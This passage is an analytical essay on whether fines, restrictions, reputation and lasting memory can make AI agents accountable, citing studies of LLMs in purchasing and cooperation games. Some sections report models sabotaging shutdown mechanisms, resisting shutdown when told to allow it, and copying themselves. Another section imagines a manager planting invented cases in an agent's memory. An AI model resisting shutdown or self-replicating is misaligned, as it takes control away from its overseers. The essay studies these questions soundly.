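where p is the chance of the penalty, L is its size and g is what the offender gains. This assumes that whoever decides cares fully about the loss. An AI agent might not, if the loss comes after its session has ended or falls on someone else. We can allow for this with a factor w, which runs from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for full concern:

w × p × L > g

Suppose an agent gains 100 by wrongly refusing a claim and faces a 0.2 chance of a penalty of 1,000. If w is 1, the left side is 200, which exceeds the gain, so the threat deters the agent. If w is 0.4, the left side is 80, and the threat won't deter the agent unless the penalty exceeds 1,250 or the chance of it exceeds 0.25. If w is 0, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

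Forgetting matters for deterrence if the agent forgets the threat, because it will then act as if p were 0. A better memory does not by itself raise w, and a short life does not necessarily lower it. A man with a week to live may still care how a fine would affect his children's inheritance. Similarly, an agent whose session is about to end might give weight to a loss that falls on the shop if that loss would set back the agent's goals.

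### Purchasing agents and fines

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how agents respond to threats they have only read about. They asked twelve language models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant, to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation required the supplier to be certified. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule would save $2,400. Some versions of the instructions also gave the size of the fine and described how likely an audit was. They ran each version 25 times.

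When the instructions said that the regulation required certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, compliance returned to 100%. Even if it were certain, the $2,400 fine would only have cancelled the saving from breaking the rule. Once the instructions mentioned a fine, the model behaved much as Becker's condition predicts, although it had also complied when no fine was threatened.

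A study of daycare centres found something similar among parents, who collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. Five of the twelve models, however, still complied every time with the small fine in place. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amount of the penalty out of the instructions for models that treat it as a price.

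News of someone else's punishment greatly increased compliance. With a more softly worded rule and a weak threat, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when it read that another company had been fined, and Gemini's rose from 12% to 80%. These agents had suffered no penalty and had no memory of one. The news may also have worked by showing that the authorities took the rule seriously, so the increase is not purely evidence of deterrence.

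Agents often failed to comply even when they knew about the threat. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model under the same soft wording and weak threat. The fine would also have fallen on the company, so the agents that responded to it were acting as though the company's money mattered. This doesn't show that an agent would respond to a penalty aimed at itself.

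### Whether an agent can receive a penalty

Hu and Rong begin with a 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal liability, and the software received no penalty.

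Hu and Rong call what was missing "consequence reception", which occurs when a sanction durably changes whatever generates a system's later behaviour. Neither identifying the system that caused the harm nor sending it a signal that it did wrong is enough. They call this signal "pain", though they leave open whether the system feels anything. They compare a system without consequence reception to patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who could explain which choices in a gambling task were harmful but kept making them.

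Some argue that an agent needs a body to receive a consequence. They define a body as anything that meets four conditions, and a long-lived computer process could qualify.

- Boundary: there is a definite thing for the sanction to harm.
- Accumulation: the effects of sanctions build up in one lasting place.
- Consolidation: those effects become durable changes in the system's structure.
- Substrate response: the changes affect what the system does next.

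Hu and Rong conclude that current agents meet none of the four conditions. On boundaries, they cite a study in which simple attacks overcame the safety training of leading models every time. On accumulation, they note that people can clear an agent's context and detach its memory, and that two open models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. On consolidation, they note that a model's weights normally stay fixed after release and that retraining can erase what it knew before. On the last condition, they argue that telling a model about its punishment only adds text to its context, so removing that text removes the punishment.

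This is convincing for an agent with no storage, but less so for one with memory files. Suppose the shop takes away an OpenClaw agent's power to reject claims, and the agent writes in its standing instructions that this happened because it did not check the product version. The software will load that text at the start of every session until someone changes it. The effects of several penalties can build up in the file and change what the agent does. The coding agents that Zhou and colleagues tested responded weakly to having a user's rules in their context, following them more often but still breaking many of them.

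Hu and Rong describe an agent as a composite of weights, instructions, tools, memory and credentials. By that description, a lasting change to an agent's memory is a lasting change to the agent. They could object that the weights are still the same. But if only the weights count, the thing to punish is the model, and a penalty for one shop's mistake would change the behaviour of agents in thousands of other businesses.

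Their stronger point is that the change is easy to undo. A former prisoner cannot decide to forget his sentence, but an OpenClaw agent can edit its own instructions, and so can its owner. Outsiders may also talk the agent into making changes. The shop can limit both problems by keeping the record of the penalty in a file that the agent can read but not edit. It therefore seems better to treat reception as a matter of degree, which depends on how reliably the record affects the agent and who can remove it.

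Hu and Rong also claim that deterrence requires all four conditions. They argue that without accumulation there is no future self to expect the penalty, and that without consolidation the expectation would not last from one decision to the next. The purchasing agents are a counterexample to the claim about consolidation, because their instructions repeated the threat for each decision. The claim about accumulation is harder to dismiss, because a threat has to concern a loss that matters to the agent, and an agent with no future of its own needs some other reason to care about the loss.

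### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might give AI agents. Thin identity links an AI's action to the human or organisation behind it. Thick identity separates one AI agent from others as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the agent itself.

Thin identity is enough to make the shop pay the customer. Arbel and colleagues argue that it won't be enough in general, because people use agents to avoid making or checking every decision. They imagine a legal system that could hold only Walmart, and never the employee, responsible when an employee goes on a murderous rampage. Walmart may have had no way to foresee the killings, but the employee knew his own plans and could have chosen not to carry them out.

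Hu and Rong agree that penalising only the human is inadequate. They use Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine they cannot really control. They count Air Canada's liability to Moffatt as an example because the airline could not intervene while the chatbot composed its answer. This seems unfair to the tribunal, which had faulted the airline for not taking reasonable care. Elish's phrase suits a person with only seconds to react much better than a company with months to prepare. Air Canada could have tested the chatbot beforehand or decided not to use it, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to do so next time.

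To show why penalties need thick identity, Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. In a second version, each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna may then confess to everything so that Betty can carry on, and only punishing both will deter them.

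The law therefore has to draw its boundaries according to agents' goals. If all the sessions of the shop's agent care about the shop's success, a penalty on Thursday's session might deter Monday's. If each session cares only about its own conversation, Monday's session is in Betty's position, and w is 0.

### A company run by AIs

Inspecting a group of AI systems doesn't easily reveal which of them share goals. Arbel and colleagues propose to address this with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. The owners would give a managing AI a secure digital key, and the manager could issue other AIs more limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A public register would let a bank or customer check those permissions.

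Anything an AI did with the company's credentials would count as the company's act, so the company could not escape liability by blaming a short-lived assistant. The company, its debts and its remaining money would still exist after any session ended. The owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, though courts could hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud.

The proposal depends on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis, which is that an AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals are. If a court takes some of the company's money, the AIs that run it have less to spend on their goals, so they have reason to obey the law and to share control only with AIs they trust. Companies that choose badly will waste their resources and eventually fail.

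Suppose Max, the shop's agent, ran such a company with $5,000. If Max misled a customer, the company might lose the $240 and some damages, leaving less money for computing power. But Monday's session would have a reason to avoid that loss only if it wanted something that the company would keep pursuing after the session ended. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that some AIs may have indexical goals, which are achieved only if the AI achieves them itself. For example, a session that wanted to be the one to help would gain little from the company's future success. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to favour AIs that identify with their companies, but this is a prediction about a kind of company that does not yet exist.

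Hu and Rong object that a fine on an A-corp penalizes only a legal shell. The company loses money, but the AIs that made the decision do not change. Competition may drive badly run companies out of business, but the AIs inside them do not learn from it. Hu and Rong add that an AI with indexical goals might abandon its company and start again elsewhere.

Arbel and colleagues have a reply, because they hold that legal incentives can work on an AI that was never trained to respond to them, provided the incentives help or hinder its goals and the AI learns of them "during its operation". Fines on ordinary companies also work by giving managers information. Managers see the loss in the accounts, or read about a competitor's loss, and change what the company does. The purchasing experiment supports their view, since information about a fine on a company changed what several models chose without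 changing their weights.

The reply works well for general deterrence but less well for reform. If a fault in the model makes it misread warranties, a series of fines could bankrupt the company without correcting the fault, and its owners might then start another company with the same model.

### Punishment in a game with shared money

Experiments on people suggest that the power to punish can sustain cooperation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether it does the same for language models. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens, but the group gets back 1.6.

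In one version, players see what the others contributed and can then punish them anonymously. Each punishment point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target. A player gains six tokens by withholding ten, so two points cancel the gain and three turn it into a loss. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, adding the punishment stage raised contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens.

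Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. With the punishment stage, last-round contributions fell slightly at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. At three of the sizes, players who contributed more tended to receive more punishment, which would discourage cooperation if it had any effect. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

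This is weak evidence that penalties cannot deter AI agents. It comes from one model family, and Teo warns that the pattern of who punished whom was unstable. The software also recorded a zero when it could not read a model's decision about punishment, so it may have missed some penalties. More fundamentally, the prompts for the contribution decision, as Teo prints them, describe the pot and the earlier rounds but not punishment. If the models saw only those prompts, they did not know about the threat when deciding how much to give, so general deterrence could not have worked.

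*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a related experiment in which agents could choose between groups with and without sanctions. Models trained to reason step by step often failed to keep up cooperation. More traditional models did better, though they used sanctions differently than people do.

### Agents that care too little or too much

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that the usual penalties suit AI agents badly. People fear fines and prison because they value money and freedom, which AI agents do not value by default. Many of the agents' failures also come from a lack of competence. Kolt's example is a customer service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policies because the situation is unfamiliar. Similarly, the shop's agent may well have misled the customer because it could not tell which warranty applied, in which case a threat would not have helped.

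The A-corp is partly an answer to Kolt's first point, since an AI can need money without valuing it for its own sake. But Kolt also warns against making agents care about money or freedom. An agent with its own financial interests would have conflicts of interest with the people it works for, and one that valued its freedom could have a reason to resist being shut down, which would weaken one of the main ways of stopping a misbehaving agent.

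Some models resist shutdown in tests. Arbel and colleagues describe initial experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told they would never run again. Hu and Rong cite later tests of thirteen models, in which the most resistant model interfered up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

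Raising w therefore has a drawback. An agent that cares more about a future loss has more reason to obey the law, but also more reason to hide evidence or disable whatever would impose the loss. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an AI that identifies with its company should mind less when one of its sessions ends, because the company survives. That identification might make routine shutdowns easier, but it would also give the AI a reason to resist the company's dissolution, the most severe penalty their scheme allows.

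An agent that could receive penalties might also be able to suffer from them. Hu and Rong accept this risk and say their argument is compatible with not building such agents. Hu and Rong would allow high-stakes uses, until penalties can reach the agent that decides, only under a human who can intervene in real time, whose liability matches that control, and who can always stop the agent.

Restrictions avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on what the agent values. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that those who deal with an agent should narrow its authority in proportion to a verified breach and restore it once someone has remedied the breach. According to the paper, it is unknown whether signs of disapproval from other agents would change the agent's later conduct, and the effect may differ for assistants that exist for only one task. The shop can protect its customers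 without knowing this. Even if the agent does not remember Monday and has nothing to lose, the shop can require a manager to approve every rejection until the agent reliably checks the product version.

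## Reputation and the cost of starting again under a new name

Like a restriction, a bad reputation protects customers even if the agent doesn't remember the reason for it. If a customer tells her neighbours that a shop's agent misread her warranty, they may ring a human instead. The agent doesn't need to know about this, because the protection depends on the neighbours' memory.

For this to work, the neighbours need a name that refers to the same agent over time. They also need a shared record, such as a review site, because most of them will deal with the agent only once or twice. Finally, past behaviour under that name has to predict later behaviour. If the shop gave its agent Max a different model every night, people could learn little about today's answers from last week's complaints, however carefully those were recorded.

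A reputation can also give an agent, or whoever runs it, a reason to behave well. As with a fine, this works only if whoever makes the decision knows about the record and cares about later dealings.

### How much others have to remember

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much cooperation depends on memory. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by cheating, whatever the other does.

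Suppose the game continues, and each player values a payoff in the next round at d times the same payoff now. When d is 0.8, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.4 now. Suppose also that if a player cheats, the others remember it with probability m and never cooperate with that player again. Otherwise, they carry on as before.

1. Cheating once gains 5 − 3 = 2 in the current round.
2. A cheat whom others remember gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. That loss is worth 2 × (d + d² + d³ + …), which equals 2d/(1 − d).
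3. Others remember only with probability m, so the expected loss is m × 2d/(1 − d).
4. Cooperation holds if the expected loss is at least 2, which means that m ≥ (1 − d)/d.

At d = 0.8, m has to be at least 0.25, so cooperation holds even if others forget three cheats in four. At d = 0.6, m has to be at least about 0.67. If d is below 0.5, even perfect memory is not enough. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain at a shop with regular local customers than at an airport kiosk, where few people come back. The formula does not include the cheat's own memory.

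The calculation assumes that a cheat has to keep its name. If it can instead buy a new name in the next round, and everyone fully trusts that name, cheating still gains 2 but costs only the price of the name, F, paid one round later. The price deters cheating if d × F ≥ 2, so the name must cost at least 2/d, or 2.5 at d = 0.8. If names are free, even perfect memory doesn't deter cheating, because the remembered offences are attached to names the cheat no longer uses.

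Poor memory makes the problem worse, because an agent that cheats has to buy a new name only when others remember the offence. The price of a name therefore has to rise to 2/(d × m), where m is the share of offences that others remember. If they remember half, the name must cost 5.

### Why people distrust newcomers

Nobody has to trust a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled what happens when people can freely change names and everyone knows it. A large population plays the prisoner's dilemma with random partners, and each round newcomers replace some of the players. Everyone can see the whole history of every name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

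If players had to keep their names, they could punish anyone who had just broken the rules, and nearly everyone would cooperate. If they can change names freely, an offender can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could agree to all stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. That would remove the temptation to cheat, but one mistyped key, or one player who enjoys causing trouble, would end cooperation for everybody.

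A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players sometimes cheat them. Anyone who changes names has to go through this again. Friedman and Resnick found examples on eBay, where sellers would wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and in online card trading, where the person without a reputation had to send their card first.

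In the game above, if others refused to cooperate with a newcomer for one round, the newcomer would lose 2, which is slightly too little at d = 0.8. If an established player were allowed to cheat the newcomer once instead, the newcomer would lose 3, which is enough. This also wastes less, because the established player gains 2 of the 3 that the newcomer loses.

Distrust of newcomers hurts the honest ones. If a fraction a of the players leaves each round, the average payoff falls short of full cooperation by about a/(2 − a), or roughly 5% when a is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better. An entry fee would avoid the distrust, but in their example wealthy players mind a fee only a hundredth as much as poor ones, so a fee high enough to deter the wealthy from cheating keeps the poor out.

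"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors a "once-in-a-lifetime" name. An intermediary would check each person's real identity and issue one name per person for each setting, such as an auction site, without learning which name belonged to whom. The paper compares this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope, where carbon paper copies the signature onto the name inside. The scheme relies on each participant having a real identity to check and existing only once. An AI agent meets neither condition, so the intermediary would have to issue names to the people and companies that run agents.

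### Many names at once

A cheat can also use several names at once and praise itself under each. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows how hard this is to prevent without a trusted authority that certifies identities.

Suppose a review site makes each new reviewer solve a puzzle that fully occupies an ordinary computer. Someone with fifty times the computing power can pass as fifty reviewers. If the site tests reviewers at different times, someone with a single machine can pass as any number of reviewers by solving the puzzles one after another.

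The site could ask existing members to vouch for new ones, but enough fake members can vouch for any number of others. Honest members can also be fooled if they check newcomers at different times. If there are 1,000 honest members and ten must vouch for each newcomer, a single ordinary computer can show a different name to each group of ten and gain 100 names. Douceur concludes that the conditions for preventing such attacks without an authority are unrealistic in any large system. Language models have probably made the problem worse, since one operator can now have each fake reviewer write a different, plausible review.

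### Reputation among language models

Even when names are fixed and records are accurate, agents have to use those records sensibly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of getting language models to cooperate. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

The models played four games. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and a shared-pot game like the one Teo used. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a price and gains by slightly undercutting the other. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and tried each combination of models three times.

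In this table, 0 is the payoff when everybody cheats and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

| Arrangement | What it adds to the game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 |
| Repetition | The same partner every round, with a record of the last three rounds | 0.59 |
| Simple reputation | A new partner every round, with a record of that partner's last three rounds | 0.32 |
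| Detailed reputation | The same, plus the records of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Mediation | A third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, under a plan that everyone can read | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Binding payments between players that depend on what each one does | 0.80 |

Reputation did much worse than repeated play with the same partner, although in theory all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation. The chance of another round was 0.8, and the threshold for m in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma above. The records were complete for three rounds, so a lack of memory does not seem to explain the result.

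The models punished bad reputations but did not reward good ones. When a partner had cheated in the previous round, they cheated in return 80% to 100% of the time. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. Players in the experiment could not change their names, but a player able to do so would have had a reason to, even after behaving well. More detailed records did not help, though the two reputation scores are too close to show that the extra detail did harm.

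Contracts worked best. The models proposed contracts, voted on them and decided whether to accept the winner, and the game made the payments automatically. The models did not have to remember one another, because any model that cheated lost its gain in the same round. Outside a game, somebody has to enforce the payment and the agent needs access to money. These requirements are one reason the AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose is attractive.

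Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switched to whichever models scored best. In that simulation, repetition, mediation and contracts all reached at least 0.99. They could not run this test for reputation, so reputation may look worse than it would in a population of more capable agents. Newer models may also make better use of the records.

### Rebuilding the friction that people have

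A person who wants to escape a bad reputation has to leave behind friends, relatives and a work history, and still has the same face and fingerprints. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, call this "identity friction" and point out that AI agents lack it. An agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company may close it and continue the business through a new one. Leibo and colleagues argue that institutions must rebuild this friction artificially, and describe two designs for doing so.

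The individualist design gives each agent a permanent identifier that nobody can transfer. A registrar would check who operates the agent and what code it runs, and might demand a deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules. The deposit serves the same purpose as the price F above, but an honest newcomer doesn't lose it. It could still exclude operators who cannot raise the money.

The relational design identifies an agent by its place among a supervisor, colleagues and an organisation, and the agent cannot operate until they accept it. If it causes harm, it faces the most severe consequences, but its supervisor may also lose some authority, its colleagues may go on probation, and later agents from the same source may face closer scrutiny. An agent starting again under a new name would have to find others willing to take that risk.

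Unlike an entry fee, the relational design makes it hard for even a wealthy operator to start again under a new name. But it punishes agents and organisations that may have done nothing wrong, and it gives supervisors who expect to share the blame a reason not to report faults.

Both designs need a rule for when an agent counts as new. In the individualist version, a new agent starts from default settings, with different cryptographic keys and nothing carried over from an earlier agent. An operator could meet that test simply by deleting the old agent's notes. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest barring sanctioned operators from creating new agents, or requiring them to put new agents on probation.

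Another proposal is for the companies that supply the underlying models to act as gatekeepers and refuse service to agents without valid credentials. These companies are few and easy to identify, so they cannot easily change names themselves. But anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, so an agent that a supplier refuses might continue on a model with no gatekeeper.

### Registries in use in 2026

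The best-documented public registry for AI agents makes it very little harder to start again under a new name. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for listing agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and nobody can quietly rewrite. The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026. One registry gives each agent a number that leads to a file describing it, and another collects ratings. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work.

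*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The registry of independent checks was not yet running. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

Owners are not allowed to rate their own agents, but they can get around this by opening another account, and reviewers need not have dealt with the agent at all. The median cost of faking or damaging a reputation ranged from about a quarter of a cent on Base to five and a half cents on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups of false identities. Without those reviewers, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base would have had no ratings.

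Simple averages are also easy to distort, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. Some users enter a score out of 5, others a score out of 100, and others an agent's revenue in dollars. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

A later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges that false identities can inflate reputations and expects other services to rate the reviewers. The draft also makes each agent's number a transferable token and lets the token's owner change the file the number leads to. The ratings are tied to the number, so a buyer could acquire a good record and attach a different agent to it. An owner can also register the same agent more than once. In the forum post *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a developer describes having one agent on three blockchains, with three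 separate reputations and no proof on any of the chains that it is the same agent.

A buyer can limit its losses by not relying on a single public score. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a purchasing agent that turns such a score directly into a payment decision could lose an unlimited amount. It proposes capping the agent's losses based on how much trust honest participants have extended. An attacker cannot raise this cap by creating more accounts.

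Companies also have systems, such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID, for identifying agents to one another's software. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, current systems can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes an independent registry that would tie every agent to an identified person or organisation. The registry would provide the kind of authority Douceur thought necessary, and would make it harder for an operator to abandon one agent and start another without anyone noticing the connection.

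### Which name should carry the record

Suppose Max has answered warranty questions from 1,000 customers and got 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%. The shop then switches Max to a cheaper model, which gets 10 of its first 50 answers wrong. Max's combined error rate is now 30 in 1,050, still under 3%, although customers who ask today get a wrong answer one time in five.

Users of AI companions have run into a similar problem. Leibo and colleagues describe an online community whose members have romantic relationships with chatbot personas. The chat history holds the record of a relationship, but a new model given the same history may respond very differently. The persona's name and memories then no longer predict how it will behave.

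Starting a new record with each model would make the figures accurate again, but it would also let the shop escape a bad reputation by changing models, which may be easier than changing its name. Customers could not tell that a shop with no complaints this month had hundreds last month.

It makes more sense to attach each part of the record to whatever it predicts. Whether customers get their refunds depends on the shop, so that part should follow the shop through every change of model. Misread warranties depend mostly on the model and the shop's instructions, so that part should show which version gave each answer. The warranty record would also be useful to other businesses considering the same model. Customers could still look up everything under the name Max, with the date of each change marked.

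After a change of model, a good record for accuracy should count for less until the new model has established its own, while a bad record should remain visible until there is evidence of improvement. Like the distrust newcomers face, this also disadvantages a shop that has switched to a better model. The shop can shorten the wait by putting the same few hundred warranty questions to both models and having someone independent publish the results.

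Attaching part of the record to the operator works only if people know who the operator is. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun could abandon that name and set up another agent the next day, and the maintainers of the next software project would have no reason to be wary. The shop would find this harder because it has an address and a company registration. The shop's record is also more useful to the customer than the model's. A better model might read her warranty correctly, but the shop decides whether to repay her $240.

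## Whether lasting memory would make an AI a responsible agent

Suppose the shop stops resetting Max. For a year the agent works on warranty claims without a break. It keeps a full record of its cases, writes down what it learns from complaints and trains on them every night, so its weights diverge from those of every other copy. By the end of the year it knows the regular customers and can say which mistakes it used to make and when it stopped making them.

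An agent with lasting memory could explain old decisions, keep its promises and learn from blame much better than one that starts afresh each morning. But most of this only extends what Max could already do in version C, when it could read one line about Monday. If responsibility requires something that today's agents lack altogether, more notes will not provide it. A year of experience might do more than add notes if it made Max's values its own.

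### Whether responsibility needs a history

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that we are responsible for what we do when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is our own. A shop assistant meets the first condition if seeing the right warranty would have changed her answer. The second condition takes time to meet. A child learns from many episodes, such as breaking a neighbour's window and facing his parents' anger, that his choices have effects and that other people can fairly resent or thank him for them. He makes his way of deciding his own by coming to see himself like this, based on suitable evidence, and he does not need to do so again for every act.

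After a year, Max would have some evidence of this kind. Its records would include refusals, the complaints that followed, and what happened when it changed its mind. A new session whose instructions include "you are accountable for your answers" might describe itself in the same terms, but only because the shop told it to. This difference seems real, and lasting memory could help produce it. Complaints alone don't prove much, since people also complain about printers. But a printer does not respond to reasons, so on this theory no amount of history could make it responsible.

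Harry Frankfurt held that responsibility depends on whether a person wants to be moved by the desire that actually moves him, not on his history. Two addicts may take the same drug, one hating his craving and the other glad of it. The second takes the drug willingly and is responsible for doing so, however he came to be like that. If Frankfurt is right, the year of work matters only through how it shaped what Max is like now, so a copy made in December would be as responsible for its next decision as the original.

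Frankfurt made one exception, for someone whose thoughts a manipulator controlled from moment to moment. Such a person would be a puppet, with no connected life of his own. The same would apply to an AI agent whose owner rewrote its instructions before every reply. So even on Frankfurt's view, an agent needs some stability, though an afternoon of it might be enough.

### Memories written by the owner

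Philosophers test these theories on cases of manipulation. In one by Alfred Mele, brainwashers give Sally, a very kind woman, the values of Chuck overnight. Chuck enjoys killing and deliberately made himself callous over the years. The next day Sally kills a neighbour and fully approves of what she is doing. That night the brainwashers restore her old character. Most people find it hard to blame Sally the way they blame Chuck, although the two were psychologically alike when they killed.

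Someone could do something similar to Max in a few minutes. Suppose the shop's manager wants to pay fewer refunds, so she adds 200 invented cases of dishonest customers to Max's notes, along with a line in Max's usual style: "I have learned to refuse first." The next morning, Max rejects a valid claim and defends the decision.

If Max refused because of a false note that this customer had lied twice before, it has an ordinary excuse, since it had no reason to doubt the note. Both theories can allow for that. The line about refusing first is different because it changes how Max is inclined to act. On Frankfurt's view, Max is responsible if it approves of that inclination on reflection. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, Max is not responsible, because it had taken ownership only of its old way of deciding. It might take ownership of the new one later, for example by working with it for months,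 hearing the complaints and choosing to keep it.

Sally's case favours the historical view. But Frankfurt accepted that a person with an implanted character could be responsible, and pointed out that none of us controls the circumstances that form us. His point matters for AI agents, which get all their initial values from a developer. If values from outside always excused an agent, no trained agent could be responsible, and perhaps no child brought up by parents could be either.

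Mele has explored a weaker requirement that avoids this result. An agent needs no particular history to be responsible, as long as no one has bypassed its ability to assess and control its own values. A model's first training doesn't bypass this ability, because the model doesn't have it yet. The manager's edit does, if Max has the ability. This seems the best way to treat the case. It implies that an agent could in principle be responsible on its first day, without a long memory, and that a long memory gives the agent's owner more to tamper with.

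We can't apply any historical theory without knowing who wrote what. Without a dated history of MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md file, nobody can tell whether the agent developed its "Don't stand down" attitude itself or was given it. The manager's responsibility is much clearer, because she is to blame for the invented cases whether or not Max is to blame for believing them.

### Commitment as a matter of degree

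Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes that an agent can be accountable if it is strongly enough committed to the relevant norms. An agent shows commitment to a goal by "meta-reflection", which means changing its approach when its limits change, so that it keeps doing as well as those limits allow. This test doesn't depend on the agent's past or on reading its mind.

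Human commitments vary in strength in the same way. One vegan eats meat when a restaurant offers nothing else, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. To measure a commitment, we make the goal harder to achieve and see when the agent gives up. One agent is more committed than another if everything that would make the first give up would also make the second give up, and at least one other thing would make only the second give up. Many pairs of agents can't be ranked this way. For example, someone who eats meat only when hungry is neither more nor less committed than someone who eats it only to be polite.

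Language models pass some of these tests. If a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 is 7, it might agree, whereas GPT-4 stood by the right answer. Fleig-Goldstein counts this as a genuine but limited commitment to getting things right. Such a commitment can be very narrow, as when an image generator repeatedly apologises for including an elephant and then draws another. On this account, these systems differ from people only in degree, and even a stream that flows round a rock has a very weak commitment to flowing downhill.

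Fleig-Goldstein looks at what models can do with the text in front of them and sets aside lasting changes to their weights, so an agent could show commitment within a single session. Memory matters more to how we judge the agent's failures. We excuse a driver who misses a speed-limit sign while another car is overtaking dangerously. If she missed it because she was upset about work, she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If she was drunk, and it happens twice more, she loses the licence. Roughly, a failure is excusable if the agent could not reasonably have overcome the limit that caused it, and forgivable if the agent could have. It undermines the agent's competence if the agent cannot improve enough for us to rely on it.

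Suppose Max corrects its reading of the warranty on Thursday as soon as the customer objects, but makes the same mistake on Saturday. If Max has no storage, it could not have kept the lesson. That seems to excuse the mistake, but it also seems to be a reason not to let Max handle warranties. We can't use the rough rule to decide which it is, because both categories involve limits that the agent cannot remove. If Max does have storage but didn't write the lesson down, it could have avoided the mistake, so giving an agent a memory removes an excuse as well as adding an ability.

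The best objection is that the test detects what an agent reliably pursues, not what it accepts as a norm. An agent might recycle in any weather only to win people's trust before deceiving them. Fleig-Goldstein replies that it would still be committed to recycling, as a step towards its real aim, and that people can fool us in the same way. This answers the worry about evidence well. But the paper also quotes Akeel Bilgrami's view that someone with a commitment must be ready to criticise himself, or accept criticism, when he fails to live up to it. That readiness matters more for blame than persistence does, and the deceiver lacks it, because it would regret only that its plan had suffered.

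### Whether a language model can take on a commitment

Joseph Keshet argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models have no commitments. To make a commitment, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and must regard its acts as its own. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has only malfunctioned, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. They calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is and then select one, often partly at random, and Keshet argues that a random selection is not a choice. If Keshet is right, a year of notes would only give Max more text to process.

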